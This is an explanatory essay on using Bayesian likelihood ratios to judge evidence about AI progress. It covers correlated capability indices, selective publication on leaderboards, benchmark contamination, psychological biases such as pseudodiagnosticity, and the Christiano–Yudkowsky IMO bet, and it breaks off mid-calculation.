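Forensic scientists have argued for years about whether an expert who gives a court a likelihood ratio should also give a range for it. In 2017 Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, pointed out that Bayes' rule is a method for updating one's own probabilities, and doesn't justify a juror in adopting a ratio that depends on an expert's personal choices. They recommended that experts calculate the ratio under a range of reasonable assumptions and show how much it changes.

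Critics, including the forensic statisticians Colin Aitken and Franco Taroni, replied that a probability already expresses uncertainty, so it makes little sense to be uncertain about the probability itself. In their view, an expert who isn't sure which assumptions are right should average over them and report a single ratio.

The critics' method is the one for composite scenarios, which is to average the likelihoods before taking the ratio. Suppose the milestone has a 60% chance under take-off, and a forecaster thinks its chance under continued progress is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. The average is 20%, so the ratio is 3. Averaging the two possible ratios, 6 and 2, would wrongly give 4. The theorem about averaging ratios applies when the composite scenario is in the numerator, but here it is in the denominator.

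The critics are right that one number is enough for people updating their own odds. But analysts who publish likelihood ratios for AI indicators have readers with different views about which versions are plausible, so Lund and Iyer's advice suits them better. They can give the averaged ratio and list the ratio for each version beside it. A reader who sees only the ratio of 3 can't tell whether it came from a solid estimate of 20% or from an even chance of 10% or 30%. If that reader has good reason to rule out the 30%, their ratio is 6.

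### Belief and plausibility

A more radical answer is to stop using probabilities for questions where ignorance dominates. Lohn (2026) makes this case in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. He imagines a die with a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides that nobody has seen. Someone asked for the probability of rolling a star might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has one. But only one of the six sides is known to have a star, and only two are known not to. Lohn calls the 1/6 known to have a star the Belief in a star, and the 4/6 that have or could have one its Plausibility. The gap between them measures ignorance, and it disappears once all the sides are known.

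For AI risk, Lohn suggests that experts divide 100% between certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. A probability of 25% could then mean a split of 25%, 75% and 0%, which is a confident assessment, or 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%, which is almost complete ignorance. He shows that two groups whose probabilities differ by a factor of 250, as the sceptics' and the concerned group's did in one study, could have the same Belief in catastrophe. They would then disagree about the evidence against a catastrophe and about how much they don't know, which a single probability can't show.

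Difficulties arise when analysts combine evidence. Lohn takes two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If each expert assigns the rest to ignorance, the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%. If they instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, the standard rule, Dempster's, gives 4.2%. For the same assessments, Yager's rule, which counts conflict between the experts as ignorance, gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with different and sometimes paradoxical results is an important shortcoming. He offers the approach as a way to help people think and communicate about risk, and doesn't claim that it is more accurate than probability.

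A Bayesian can reply that probability already separates ignorance from randomness. Suppose someone starts by treating every proportion of stars on the die as equally probable. After seeing three sides, one with a star and two blank, they should give each hidden side a 40% chance of having a star and the next roll a 37% chance of landing on one. If they then look at a fourth side, the chance for the roll rises to 50% if that side has a star and falls to 28% if it is blank. If they already knew every side, looking again would not change the chance. Their ignorance is reflected in how far the forecast would move, which is what the value of information measures.

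The computer scientist Judea Pearl made a stronger objection in 1990, arguing that beliefs updated by these rules can't serve as a basis for rational decisions and that simpler methods based on likelihoods combine evidence better. Lohn notes that Pearl did grant that Belief and Plausibility "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered".

For the three versions of take-off, a forecaster who uses no weights can say only that the likelihood of the 40-hour milestone lies between 10% and 90%. That range accurately reflects what the scenario's text supports, much like a low Belief with a high Plausibility. A Bayesian adds weights and gets 62% or 38%, but these figures depend more on the forecaster's judgement than on the text. Still, an organisation that has to decide this year whether to prepare can't act on a range from 10% to 90%. Whatever it does, it will act as if some weights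 were right, and people can criticise those weights more easily if they are written down.

Lohn's practical advice doesn't depend on this argument. He wants policymakers to keep asking experts for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. Those questions are just as useful when experts estimate a likelihood. An expert who gives the milestone a 40% chance under continued progress may have studied METR's trend closely, or may have picked a number near the middle because they had no idea.

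## How should overlapping readings and selective reports be counted?

Forecasters usually follow several indicators and have to combine what they learn. Multiplying the likelihood ratios, or adding their weights in decibans, gives the right answer only if the readings are conditionally independent. This means that once we assume a scenario is true, one reading tells us nothing more about the other. The chain rule of probability covers every case. Under scenario A, the probability of two readings together is

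P(E₁ and E₂ | A) = P(E₁ | A) × P(E₂ | E₁, A)

Dividing this by the same expression for a rival scenario, B, gives the ratio for both readings:

[P(E₁ | A) / P(E₁ | B)] × [P(E₂ | E₁, A) / P(E₂ | E₁, B)]

The forecaster therefore has to calculate the second ratio given the first reading. Suppose each of two readings has a 60% chance under A and a 20% chance under B, a ratio of 3. If they are conditionally independent, their combined ratio is 9. But suppose the second nearly follows from the first, so that once the first is known, the second has a 95% chance under A and a 90% chance under B. The second ratio is then 1.06, and the combined ratio is only 3.2. The forecaster would learn more if the second reading failed to appear, because that has a 5% chance under A and a 10% chance under B, a ratio of 2 against A.

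*Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* gives an example from arguments about AI. Some theories made it seem unlikely that anyone could build a model like GPT-4 and control it by training it on people's ratings of its answers, so that success counted against them. Researchers also found other ways to steer language models, such as LoRA, which trains a small set of extra parameters, and activation engineering, which alters the signals inside a model as it runs. Someone who already knew about GPT-4 had little reason to find these surprising, whichever theory they held. Each new paper should therefore barely change the odds, unless a rival theory specifically implied that the later techniques would fail. People who react to every paper separately can come to feel that the evidence is overwhelming when they have only repeated the same judgement. Max H suggests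 multiplying the likelihood ratios as a check. If the product is enormous but none of the evidence seemed surprising, the ratios are probably wrong.

Repeating a medical test causes the same problem. For the disease that affects one person in 1,000, a positive result had a ratio of 20. Two independent positives would have a ratio of 400 and raise the probability of disease to 29%. But if a healthy person who tests positive once has an 80% chance of testing positive again for the same reason, the second result has a ratio of only 1.25, and the probability of disease after both results is 2.4%. A different kind of test would be more useful, because it would probably go wrong for different reasons.

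### Did two capability indices confirm each other?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number for each AI model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in the index in April 2024, and calls this consistent with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. The essay *METR Time Horizons* uses the index as a "sanity check" on METR's trend, which might have come from METR's choice of coding tasks.

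The check is stronger if both measures were unlikely to bend upwards without an acceleration in AI progress. Their tasks are fairly different. A reader commenting on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* points out that a model raises its index score by doing well on several benchmarks on which other models do poorly, and its time horizon by succeeding more consistently at longer coding tasks. But the two measures cover many of the same models, and both infer a model's ability from the tasks it passes.

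They could therefore share an error. Suppose models improve steadily, but newer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than older tasks did. A small gain in ability then lets models solve many more of the newer tasks, so progress seems to speed up when models reach them. Many new reasoning benchmarks appeared around 2024, and METR's test suite combines a set of very short tasks with sets of longer ones. The statistical methods behind both measures are meant to place easy and hard tasks on one scale, but they rely on assumptions about how success rises with ability. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* also advises caution about the index's estimates from before 2023, which help determine how slow the earlier trend was.

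Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: the index, METR's time horizons and a combined maths score. The result held across four ways of preparing the data, including one that stops more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. Release frequency is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but these checks don't address how sharply the tasks separate models. The three findings also aren't independent, because the maths score and the index both use FrontierMath.

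The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It is a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that this is because developers explicitly targeted maths and programming in training and did not focus on this kind of work. It also warns that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration.

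Here is how a forecaster might combine these readings (the likelihoods are invented, and each one assumes the readings above it):

| Reading | Progress sped up broadly | Progress sped up only where developers focused their training | Progress did not speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The index bends upwards | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| Time horizons bend upwards | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| WeirdML scores don't bend | 40% | 70% | 80% |
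| All three | 32% | 50% | 8% |

The index favours broad acceleration over none by a factor of 4.5. Time horizons add a factor of only 1.8, because an artefact that bent one measure might well have bent the other. Together they give a ratio of 8. A forecaster who gave the second bend the same 20% chance as the first would get 20. So the two measures corroborate each other, but less than they seem to. They provide almost no evidence on whether the acceleration was broad. The best evidence on that is WeirdML, which weakly favours the narrower acceleration, by a factor of 1.75.

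### Reports and chains of testimony

Forecasters seldom observe an AI system's abilities directly. They read a company's announcement or a journalist's account of it, so the likelihood they need is the likelihood of the report. Schum and Martin, in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, worked out the mathematics for witnesses in court. A witness may report an event that happened (a hit) or one that didn't (a false positive). If these rates are the same under every scenario, then

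P(report | A) = P(event | A) × hit rate + [1 − P(event | A)] × false-positive rate

Suppose a company announces 95% of the breakthroughs it makes, and has a 10% chance of announcing one it hasn't made:

| Likelihood of the breakthrough under A | Likelihood under B | Ratio for the breakthrough | Ratio for the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 3 | 2.3 |
| 6% | 2% | 3 | 1.3 |
| 0.6% | 0.2% | 3 | 1.03 |

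The breakthrough has the same likelihood ratio in every row, but an announcement is much more likely to be false when real breakthroughs are rare. In the second row, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1% for the announcement to be as informative as it is in the first. Surprising claims therefore need more reliable sources than ordinary ones do.

The rates can also depend on the scenario, because a company that needs to reassure investors may be more tempted to exaggerate if progress is slow. Raising the false-positive rate to 30% under B cuts the ratio in the first row from 2.3 to 1.4. Conversely, Schum and Martin show that testimony is worth more when it goes against the witness's preferences, as when a company reports that its own model failed.

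An honest witness can be unreliable. *How to Think about Historical Evidence about Anything* sets out Schum's three questions about a witness: whether they believe what they say, whether they based that belief on what they observed, and whether their senses were accurate. A company can report a benchmark score in good faith and still mislead people if the benchmark is faulty.

Every further link in the chain weakens the evidence. Suppose the forecaster learns of the announcement in the first row only from a news site, which has a 90% chance of reporting it if the company made it and a 20% chance if the company didn't. The ratio then falls from 2.3 to 1.6. Schum and Martin show that if each link depends only on the one before it, a weak link weakens the evidence equally wherever it lies, so an excellent news source can't make up for a loose connection between the breakthrough and the scenario.

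Additional reports of the same breakthrough can strengthen the evidence, but their combined likelihood ratio can't exceed 3, the ratio for seeing the breakthrough oneself. One report has a ratio of 2.3. If a second source with the same error rates checks independently and also reports the breakthrough, the combined ratio is 2.9. If the second source merely repeats the first, the ratio stays at 2.3. Multiplying 2.3 by itself would overstate the evidence, since it gives about 5.

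People often miss the overlap between pieces of evidence. Schum and Martin gave 20 students written testimony from 12 invented criminal cases and asked how strongly each item favoured guilt or innocence. When two equally credible witnesses said the same thing, the students gave the second about as much weight as the first. The students then estimated the separate probabilities behind each judgement, such as the chance that a witness would say the defendant was at the scene if the defendant had not been there. When Schum and Martin combined these estimates, the second witness counted for much less. The students evidently understood the overlap once the questions drew attention to it. The experiment was small and tested only whether the students' judgements were consistent, since the invented cases had no correct answers.

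### When only good results are published

Selective publication can weaken evidence even when every published result is accurate. Suppose a test has a 60% chance of an impressive result under fast progress and a 20% chance under slow progress, a likelihood ratio of 3. A company runs five such tests and publishes one impressive result if it gets any. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one impressive result is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, under fast progress and 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, under slow progress. The likelihood ratio for the published result is therefore about 1.5.

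| Tests the company ran | Ratio for fast progress if at least one impressed | Ratio if none did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1/32 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1/1,024 |

If the company had published all five results and only one was impressive, the five together would favour slow progress by more than 5 to 1. Readers who see only the impressive result and assume it was the only test would think the evidence favoured fast progress by 3 to 1.

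If readers know that the company ran five tests, its silence is itself a strong reading. According to Schum and Martin, a failure to produce evidence in court can be at least as informative as testimony. But companies stay silent for many reasons. Before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an essay from Epoch AI noted that Google might release the results of AlphaProof, its theorem-proving system, only if they were impressive. The author wasn't sure how to adjust a forecast for this. Hearing nothing would have been some evidence of a poor result, but the essay also suggested that Google might have stopped investing in the system.

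Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by asking users to choose the better of two unnamed models' answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. They identified 27 private versions from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release. Every score contains some luck, so the best of many scores tends to be too high even if the versions are equally good. To check this, the researchers entered the same model twice. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries.

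That gap is within the scores' margins of error, so a company that can choose between two scores can choose the luckier one. But selection also finds better models. The team entered two different versions of another model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, and some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. A forecaster also shouldn't treat Meta's 27 versions as 27 independent tests, because versions of one model probably have similar strengths. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the private tests are on record regardless of what the researchers think of the site.

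### When developers train for the benchmark

A widely watched benchmark gives developers a reason to train for it. Suppose that, if no developer trained for it, a high score would have a 60% chance under fast progress and a 20% chance under slow progress. If there is also a 50% chance, under either scenario, that developers train for it well enough to get a high score regardless, the likelihoods of a high score rise to 80% and 60%, and their ratio falls from 3 to 1.3. The likelihoods of a low score fall from 40% and 80% to 20% and 40%, so a low score still favours slow progress by 2 to 1 but is half as likely to occur.

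Singh and colleagues measured this effect by training versions of a model on the same amount of data but varying how much of it came from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tasks. Someone who saw only the ArenaHard result would have greatly overestimated the model's general ability.

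Developers can also train on a benchmark by accident. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix 500 real faults in public software, and the correct fixes are also public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which researchers used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. The researchers also examined 138 problems that an earlier model often failed and found that 59.4% had serious flaws, such as tests that required a particular function name the instructions never mentioned. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning included details from the software's later release notes. Solving such a problem is better evidence of memory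 than of skill. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but soon found problems with that too and withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Even a model that solved every sound task would have to pass about a third of the broken ones to score 80.3%, so a forecaster can't take the rise as a straightforward measure of coding ability. Passing broken tasks doesn't prove that models had memorised answers, though, because some of those tasks have tests so lax that incomplete solutions pass.

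Training for a benchmark can have a legitimate purpose. A company that wants its models to write better software will train them on software, and the skills they gain may be valuable. Such training still lowers the likelihood ratio for the claim that AI is improving in general, because a focused effort could have produced the same scores without broad progress. Forecasters can reduce the problem by using private tasks that developers haven't seen, and by comparing popular benchmarks with obscure ones that require similar skills. If scores rise on both, training for the popular one is a less likely explanation.

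## Why does striking evidence seem to prove more than it does?

When something striking happens in AI, people readily see which scenario would explain it, but they often don't ask how probable it was under a rival scenario. Instead, they gather more facts about the hypothesis they already have in mind. Psychologists call this habit pseudodiagnosticity, because people treat the facts as diagnostic without knowing how probable those facts are under the alternative.

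Michael Doherty and three colleagues introduced the term in 1979. They gave people two facts, two hypotheses and a choice of any two of the four likelihoods. Only a pair that covers the same fact under both hypotheses makes a likelihood ratio, and the overwhelming majority chose some other pair. Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues (1981), in *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity*, repeated the task with 167 students. Each student imagined being a diver who had found a pot with a wide mouth and a curved handle. The pot came from one of two islands, which were equally likely. The students could uncover two of these percentages before naming an island:

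| | Coral Island | Shell Island |
|---|---|---|
| Pots with a wide mouth | 61% | 66% |
| Pots with a curved handle | 52% | 58% |

A student who uncovers only the Coral column learns that most Coral pots look like this one, and will probably answer Coral. But both features are slightly more common on Shell pots, so each one favours Shell by a likelihood ratio of about 1.1.

On the first of four such problems, 20% of the 87 students in the control group uncovered a complete row. On the fourth, 33% did, which is no better than choosing at random, since two of the six possible pairs are rows. After each problem, the students learned whether they had named the right island, but this feedback often reinforced the mistake. On the third problem, 41 control students chose a useless pair and got the right answer by luck, and all 41 chose a useless pair again on the fourth.

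After answering, the other 80 students had to uncover a third percentage, which always completed a row. Their success rate at choosing a row rose from 26% to 71%. Most of the improvement came from students who had just been wrong and could now see why. Forecasters rarely get this kind of lesson, because they may wait years for an answer and nobody shows them the likelihoods they neglected.

Medical training doesn't seem to prevent the error. *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data* (Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues, 1996) describes an experiment in which 65 advanced medical students had to decide which of two equally common diseases a patient had. The patient had a fever and a rash, and 84% of people with disease A get a rash. The students could look up one more percentage, and only the share of people with disease B who get a rash would complete the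 likelihood ratio. Eleven students chose the percentage that completed the ratio on both of their problems, compared with about seven expected if they had all chosen at random.

People do much better when they can see both likelihoods. In another experiment, they had to find out whether an imaginary creature was a Glom or a Fizo, using a table of how common various features were in each species. They strongly tended to ask about the features that best separated the two. When Doherty and a colleague used the same story for both kinds of task, people chose well if the table showed the likelihoods in pairs, and badly if they had to look for the second one themselves. People seem to have trouble noticing that a number is missing. Readers of a published scenario that lists only what will happen in a take-off also have to look for the second likelihood themselves.

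### Which questions do people prefer to ask?

Even when people can see all the relevant percentages, they don't choose questions only by how informative they are. McKenzie's *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation* reviews evidence that people favour questions whose answer is nearly certain if their own hypothesis is true. In one example with two imaginary species, 90% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos gurgle, while 50% of Gloms and 10% of Fizos breathe fire. If the species are equally common, asking about either trait is equally informative on average. But people testing whether a creature is a Glom prefer to ask about gurgling. Learning that it gurgles multiplies the odds that it is a Glom by only 1.8, compared with 5 for learning that it breathes fire.

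A forecaster testing for a take-off might similarly choose an indicator that a take-off almost guarantees, and then feel confirmed when it appears. McKenzie points out that preferring such questions is merely inefficient if people evaluate the answers correctly. To do that, the forecaster would have to treat the expected "yes" as weak evidence for a take-off and a "no" as strong evidence against it.

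People are also more likely to ignore the rival hypothesis when their own already seems probable and predicts the evidence well. Ofir (1988), in *Pseudodiagnosticity in judgment under uncertainty*, found that people considered how likely the evidence was under the rival if their own hypothesis had a low prior but predicted the evidence well, because this helped them resolve the conflict. If the prior was also high, they ignored the rival. By this pattern, a forecaster who already expects a take-off would be the least likely to ask whether slower progress would have produced the same news.

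People can overrate striking evidence without any wish to be right. In *Hypothesis Evaluation From a Bayesian Perspective*, Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom (1983) listed the ways people could depart from Bayes' rule and looked for evidence of each. They concluded that psychologists had called several different behaviours "confirmation bias", and that some supposed biases might not be biases at all. According to Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, they attributed much of what remained to people considering only their own hypothesis and so never forming a likelihood ratio. If so, telling forecasters to be open-minded may help less than asking them how likely the evidence would be if their hypothesis were false.

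### A defence of the "biased" choice

Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009) argue in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited* that psychologists misjudged the task and that the choice they considered worthless is often the best one. Suppose 65% of people with disease A get a rash, and the rate for disease B is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The rate for B averages 50%, so the rash already favours A by 65/50, or 1.3, and raises the probability of A from 50% to 57%.

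The doctor can now look up one more number. Learning that only 10% of people with disease A get a fever would lower the probability of A to 21%. Learning instead that 90% of people with disease B get a rash would lower it only to 42%. Averaged over the possible findings, looking up a second fact about A raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by 8.4 percentage points, while looking up either of the other numbers raises it by 5.3. If the known percentage is 35%, the second fact about A helps less than either of the others. People's choices shifted in the same direction. In one experiment with a known figure of 65%, 59% of choices were for the second fact about the same hypothesis. In another with a figure of 35%, 57% were for one of the other two numbers.

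This is a good defence of the people in the experiments, but it doesn't apply well to AI because it assumes that the likelihoods of the evidence under the two hypotheses are unrelated. In AI scenarios, evidence that is likely under one hypothesis is usually likely under the other too, as spending on data centres was. Collecting more events that a take-off would bring therefore adds little until the forecaster checks how likely they are under the rival hypothesis. Crupi and colleagues also say that their analysis doesn't show that people are good at judging diagnosticity in general.

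### Extreme results and reliable ones

A result can be striking because it is extreme, even if it rests on very little data. In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, Griffin and Tversky (1992) argued that people attend too much to how extreme evidence is (its "strength") and too little to how reliable it is (its "weight"). Weight in this sense is different from the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is also called weight. Their theory explains why the same people can be overconfident when a small sample gives an extreme result and underconfident when a large sample gives a moderate one.

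Suppose an AI agent succeeds at either 60% or 40% of a company's tasks, and each task is an independent test. Each success then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of the 60% rate, and each failure has a ratio of 1/1.5.

| Result | Success rate | Ratio for the better agent | Decibans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 successes in 3 tasks | 100% | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| 10 successes in 17 tasks | 59% | 3.4 | 5.3 |
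| 60 successes in 100 tasks | 60% | about 3,300 | 35.2 |

Three successes in three tasks are exactly as informative as ten in seventeen, because only the surplus of successes over failures matters here. The hundred-task trial is far stronger evidence than either, although its 60% success rate is less striking than a perfect record.

Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues (2001), in *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets*, tested the theory in laboratory markets, where traders could lose money by misjudging information. The strength and weight of the information affected prices and traders' wealth as well as their confidence. Unreliable sources cause a related problem. *Diagnosticity and the base rate effect* describes earlier research in which a description that seemed to fit one category much better than another outweighed what people knew about how common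 the categories were, even when the description was almost worthless.

Experts can overweight alarming signs too. Ganzach (2000), in *The weighing of pathological and non-pathological information in clinical judgment*, reanalysed data from 1959 in which clinical psychologists used scores on a personality questionnaire to judge how disturbed patients were. Ganzach compared these judgements with the patients' actual diagnoses and found that the psychologists gave signs of illness too much weight relative to signs of health. Some of this may have been caution, if they thought missing an illness was worse than seeing one that wasn't there. Someone who monitors AI for danger has the same reason for caution, but should apply it when deciding what to do and leave it out of the likelihood ratio.

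### What irrelevant detail does to good evidence

Irrelevant information has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the odds. But in 1981 Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Richard Lemley reported that it weakens people's use of relevant information, which they called the dilution effect. People who learned something useful about a person made less extreme predictions if they also learned useless details.

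An earlier experiment by James Shanteau shows the effect in numbers. One box held 70% white beads and 30% red, and another held the reverse. Shanteau drew beads from one of them, putting each back, and asked people after every two beads how probable it was that they came from the mostly white box:

| Beads drawn so far | Correct probability | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 white | 84% | 69% |
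| 3 white, 1 red | 84% | 64% |
| 4 white, 2 red | 84% | 61% |

The first answer was already too low, an example of the tendency to update too little that psychologists call conservatism. Each later pair contained one white bead and one red, whose ratios cancel exactly, yet people kept moving back towards 50%, as if they were averaging the evidence when they should have been adding it.

Psychologists disagree about why useless details weaken people's predictions, which is known as the dilution effect. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes it partly to a reasonable rule of everyday speech, that people don't usually mention things unless they matter. Peters and Rothbart's *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* found that useless details can change how well a person seems to fit a category. Details that make someone seem less typical weaken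 the prediction, and other details can remove the effect or reverse it. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* re-examined the question by asking people for likelihood ratios directly, and its title rejects the idea that anything is diluted.

If readers assume that everything in a report is relevant, a long dashboard of AI indicators with likelihood ratios near 1 may weaken their response to the two or three that help distinguish between hypotheses. A striking event usually reaches readers by itself, which gives it an advantage over good evidence in the middle of a long report. Analysts can reduce the problem by leaving out useless indicators or by printing each indicator's likelihood ratio beside it.

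### Does vivid presentation persuade?

Vividness is one possible reason that striking evidence seems to prove more than it does. Vivid information is concrete, emotionally interesting and easy to picture. Research is unclear on whether it persuades better than statistics do, although many people in marketing and public health believe it does.

Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence on whether vivid information is more persuasive in 1982 and called the effect "weak if existent at all". Kisielius and Sternthal reported in *Examining the Vividness Controversy* (1986) that vividness often had no effect on attitudes and could help or hurt a message. Taylor, Thompson and two colleagues later suggested that the effect was an illusion. In two experiments, people rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but their own attitudes changed no more than those of people who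 received plain ones.

A later meta-analysis gives more support to the idea that vividness persuades. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. Vivid messages had an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations on attitudes and 0.39 on what people intended to do. An effect of 0.31 means that the average person who received the vivid version was more persuaded than about 62% of those who received the plain one, compared with 50% if vividness had no effect.

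The true effect is probably smaller. Blondé and Girandola excluded studies that reported a non-significant result without enough data to calculate its size, and including them would probably have lowered the average. They had to leave out 30 of the 57 eligible articles because the text or the data were unavailable. When an experiment had several levels of vividness, they compared only the highest and the lowest.

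Experiments support only a modest average effect of vividness on attitudes and intentions, which varies with the topic and with how much people remember and think about the message. There is also some evidence that people remember vivid information better. But the experiments didn't test whether people had misjudged a likelihood ratio. So when a dramatic AI video seems to have convinced the public of something, vividness is a possible explanation but shouldn't be the default one, because people who neglect the rival scenario would make the same mistake with a plain table of figures.

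### Memorable, surprising and discriminating

People call a reading striking for at least three reasons. It may be memorable, they may have thought it improbable, or its probability may differ greatly between rival scenarios. Only the last affects the odds between those scenarios. The four invented readings below differ in all three respects. The forecaster starts with a 25% probability of fast progress and 75% of slow progress, and "overall chance" is the probability the forecaster gave the reading before seeing it.

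| Reading | Memorable? | Chance if progress is fast | Chance if progress is slow | Overall chance | Ratio for fast | Probability of fast afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A delivery robot knocks over a prime minister on live television | Very | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 | 25% |
| A company launches a model with record benchmark scores at a lavish event | Fairly | 99% | 95% | 96% | 1.04 | 26% |
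| Official statistics show that accountants' hours fell by 30% in a year while their output rose | Hardly | 10% | 1% | 3% | 10 | 77% |
| At the end of 2028, small firms still need a person to check the tax returns that AI prepares | No | 20% | 80% | 65% | 1/4 | 8% |

The robot is by far the most surprising reading, but it doesn't change the forecaster's probability of fast progress. The tax returns cut that probability by two thirds, even though they came out as the forecaster expected.

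How surprising a reading is and how well it discriminates between scenarios are easy to confuse because they are related. Bayes' rule multiplies a scenario's probability by its likelihood (the chance of the reading if that scenario is true) divided by the overall chance of the reading. Since no likelihood can exceed 100%, a reading with an overall chance of 50% can at most double the probability of any scenario. So only a surprising reading can make an improbable scenario probable in one step. But many surprising readings don't, and an unsurprising one can almost rule a scenario out.

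Surprise also depends on what the forecaster believed beforehand. A forecaster who started with a 75% probability of fast progress would have given the tax returns an overall chance of 35% instead of 65%. The returns would have been a bigger surprise, but the likelihood ratio would have been the same.

Memory adds a further distortion, because people tend to remember surprising, emotional and consequential events most clearly. Forecasters who try to recall the evidence at the end of a year may think of the robot before the tax returns, so they need to record dull readings too, including things that didn't happen.

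### When every listed scenario made the reading improbable

Surprise is still useful as a warning that the list of scenarios may be incomplete. Suppose a forecaster gives fast and slow progress 49% each and keeps 2% for scenarios that nobody has described. The forecaster then sees a reading that had a 0.1% chance under each listed scenario. If the reading had a 20% chance under the undescribed scenarios, their combined probability rises from 2% to about 80%.

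The robot also had a 0.1% chance under both scenarios, but it would be absurd to rewrite a theory of AI progress because of it. It was improbable because of details such as the prime minister and the live broadcast, which would be improbable in any sensible scenario. Any exact benchmark score is improbable for the same reason. To judge whether a score is surprising in a way that matters, the forecaster can estimate the probability of a result at least that far from what the scenarios predicted.

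A significance test answers this question with its p-value. As with the loaded die, reading a p-value as odds overstates the evidence. In *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, Berger and Sellke (1987) argued that p-values can't be reconciled with measures of evidence that compare hypotheses. If a measurement follows a bell curve and has a p-value of 5%, or 1 in 20, a rival hypothesis that only moves the centre of the curve can make that measurement at most 6.8 times as probable as the tested hypothesis does, and only if it predicts exactly the value that occurred. A small p-value is still a good reason to look for another explanation.

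The search should begin with dull possibilities. McKenzie gives the example of a physician whose test results leave no obvious explanation for a patient's symptoms, and who must decide what further information to gather. An AI forecaster should first check whether the report is accurate and the benchmark is sound. If so, the forecaster can describe a new scenario and write down what it predicts for other indicators. Like the trickster hypothesis, the scenario gains little support from fitting the evidence that inspired it, so most of the evidence about it will have to come from later readings of those other indicators.

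## What did two headline AI events tell apart?

In July 2025, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. A year later, AI agents broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Forecasters had published in advance what they thought a medal would mean, but most of the evidence about what the break-ins meant came from experiments that investigators ran afterwards.

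### A bet worth one bit

The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have long disagreed about how AI will develop, and Christiano expects a smoother path to powerful AI than Yudkowsky does. In November 2021 they looked for a forecast on which they differed. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records what they found. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. The weights of evidence for Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's were therefore

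if an AI wins gold: log₂ (16% / 8%) = 1 bit

if no AI wins gold: log₂ (84% / 92%) = −0.13 bits, or about an eighth of a bit for Christiano

A medal would be much stronger evidence than four years without one, but both men thought a medal unlikely. If Yudkowsky's 16% was right, the expected weight in his favour was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or 0.05 bits (0.15 decibans). It would take nearly 70 independent bets like this to reach an expected total of 10 decibans. Christiano admitted that such updates are slow and would have preferred a bigger portfolio of bets.

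It is also unclear what the one bit is evidence about. Christiano first wrote that someone who trusted the two men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold medal. A reader objected that 5% more trust would be reasonable, since neither man had put much effort into the question, and Christiano largely agreed. The bet compared what each man had concluded after a few hours' thought, and either man's theory of AI could be right even if he guessed badly about a mathematics contest.

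Christiano also announced how a medal would change his mind about larger questions. One was whether transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive by 2040. The other was whether there would be a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump to far more powerful systems. He said he might go from 25% to 40% on the first and from 30% to 50% on the second. In odds, these are moves from 1:3 to 2:3 and from 3:7 to 1:1, which give the likelihood ratios:

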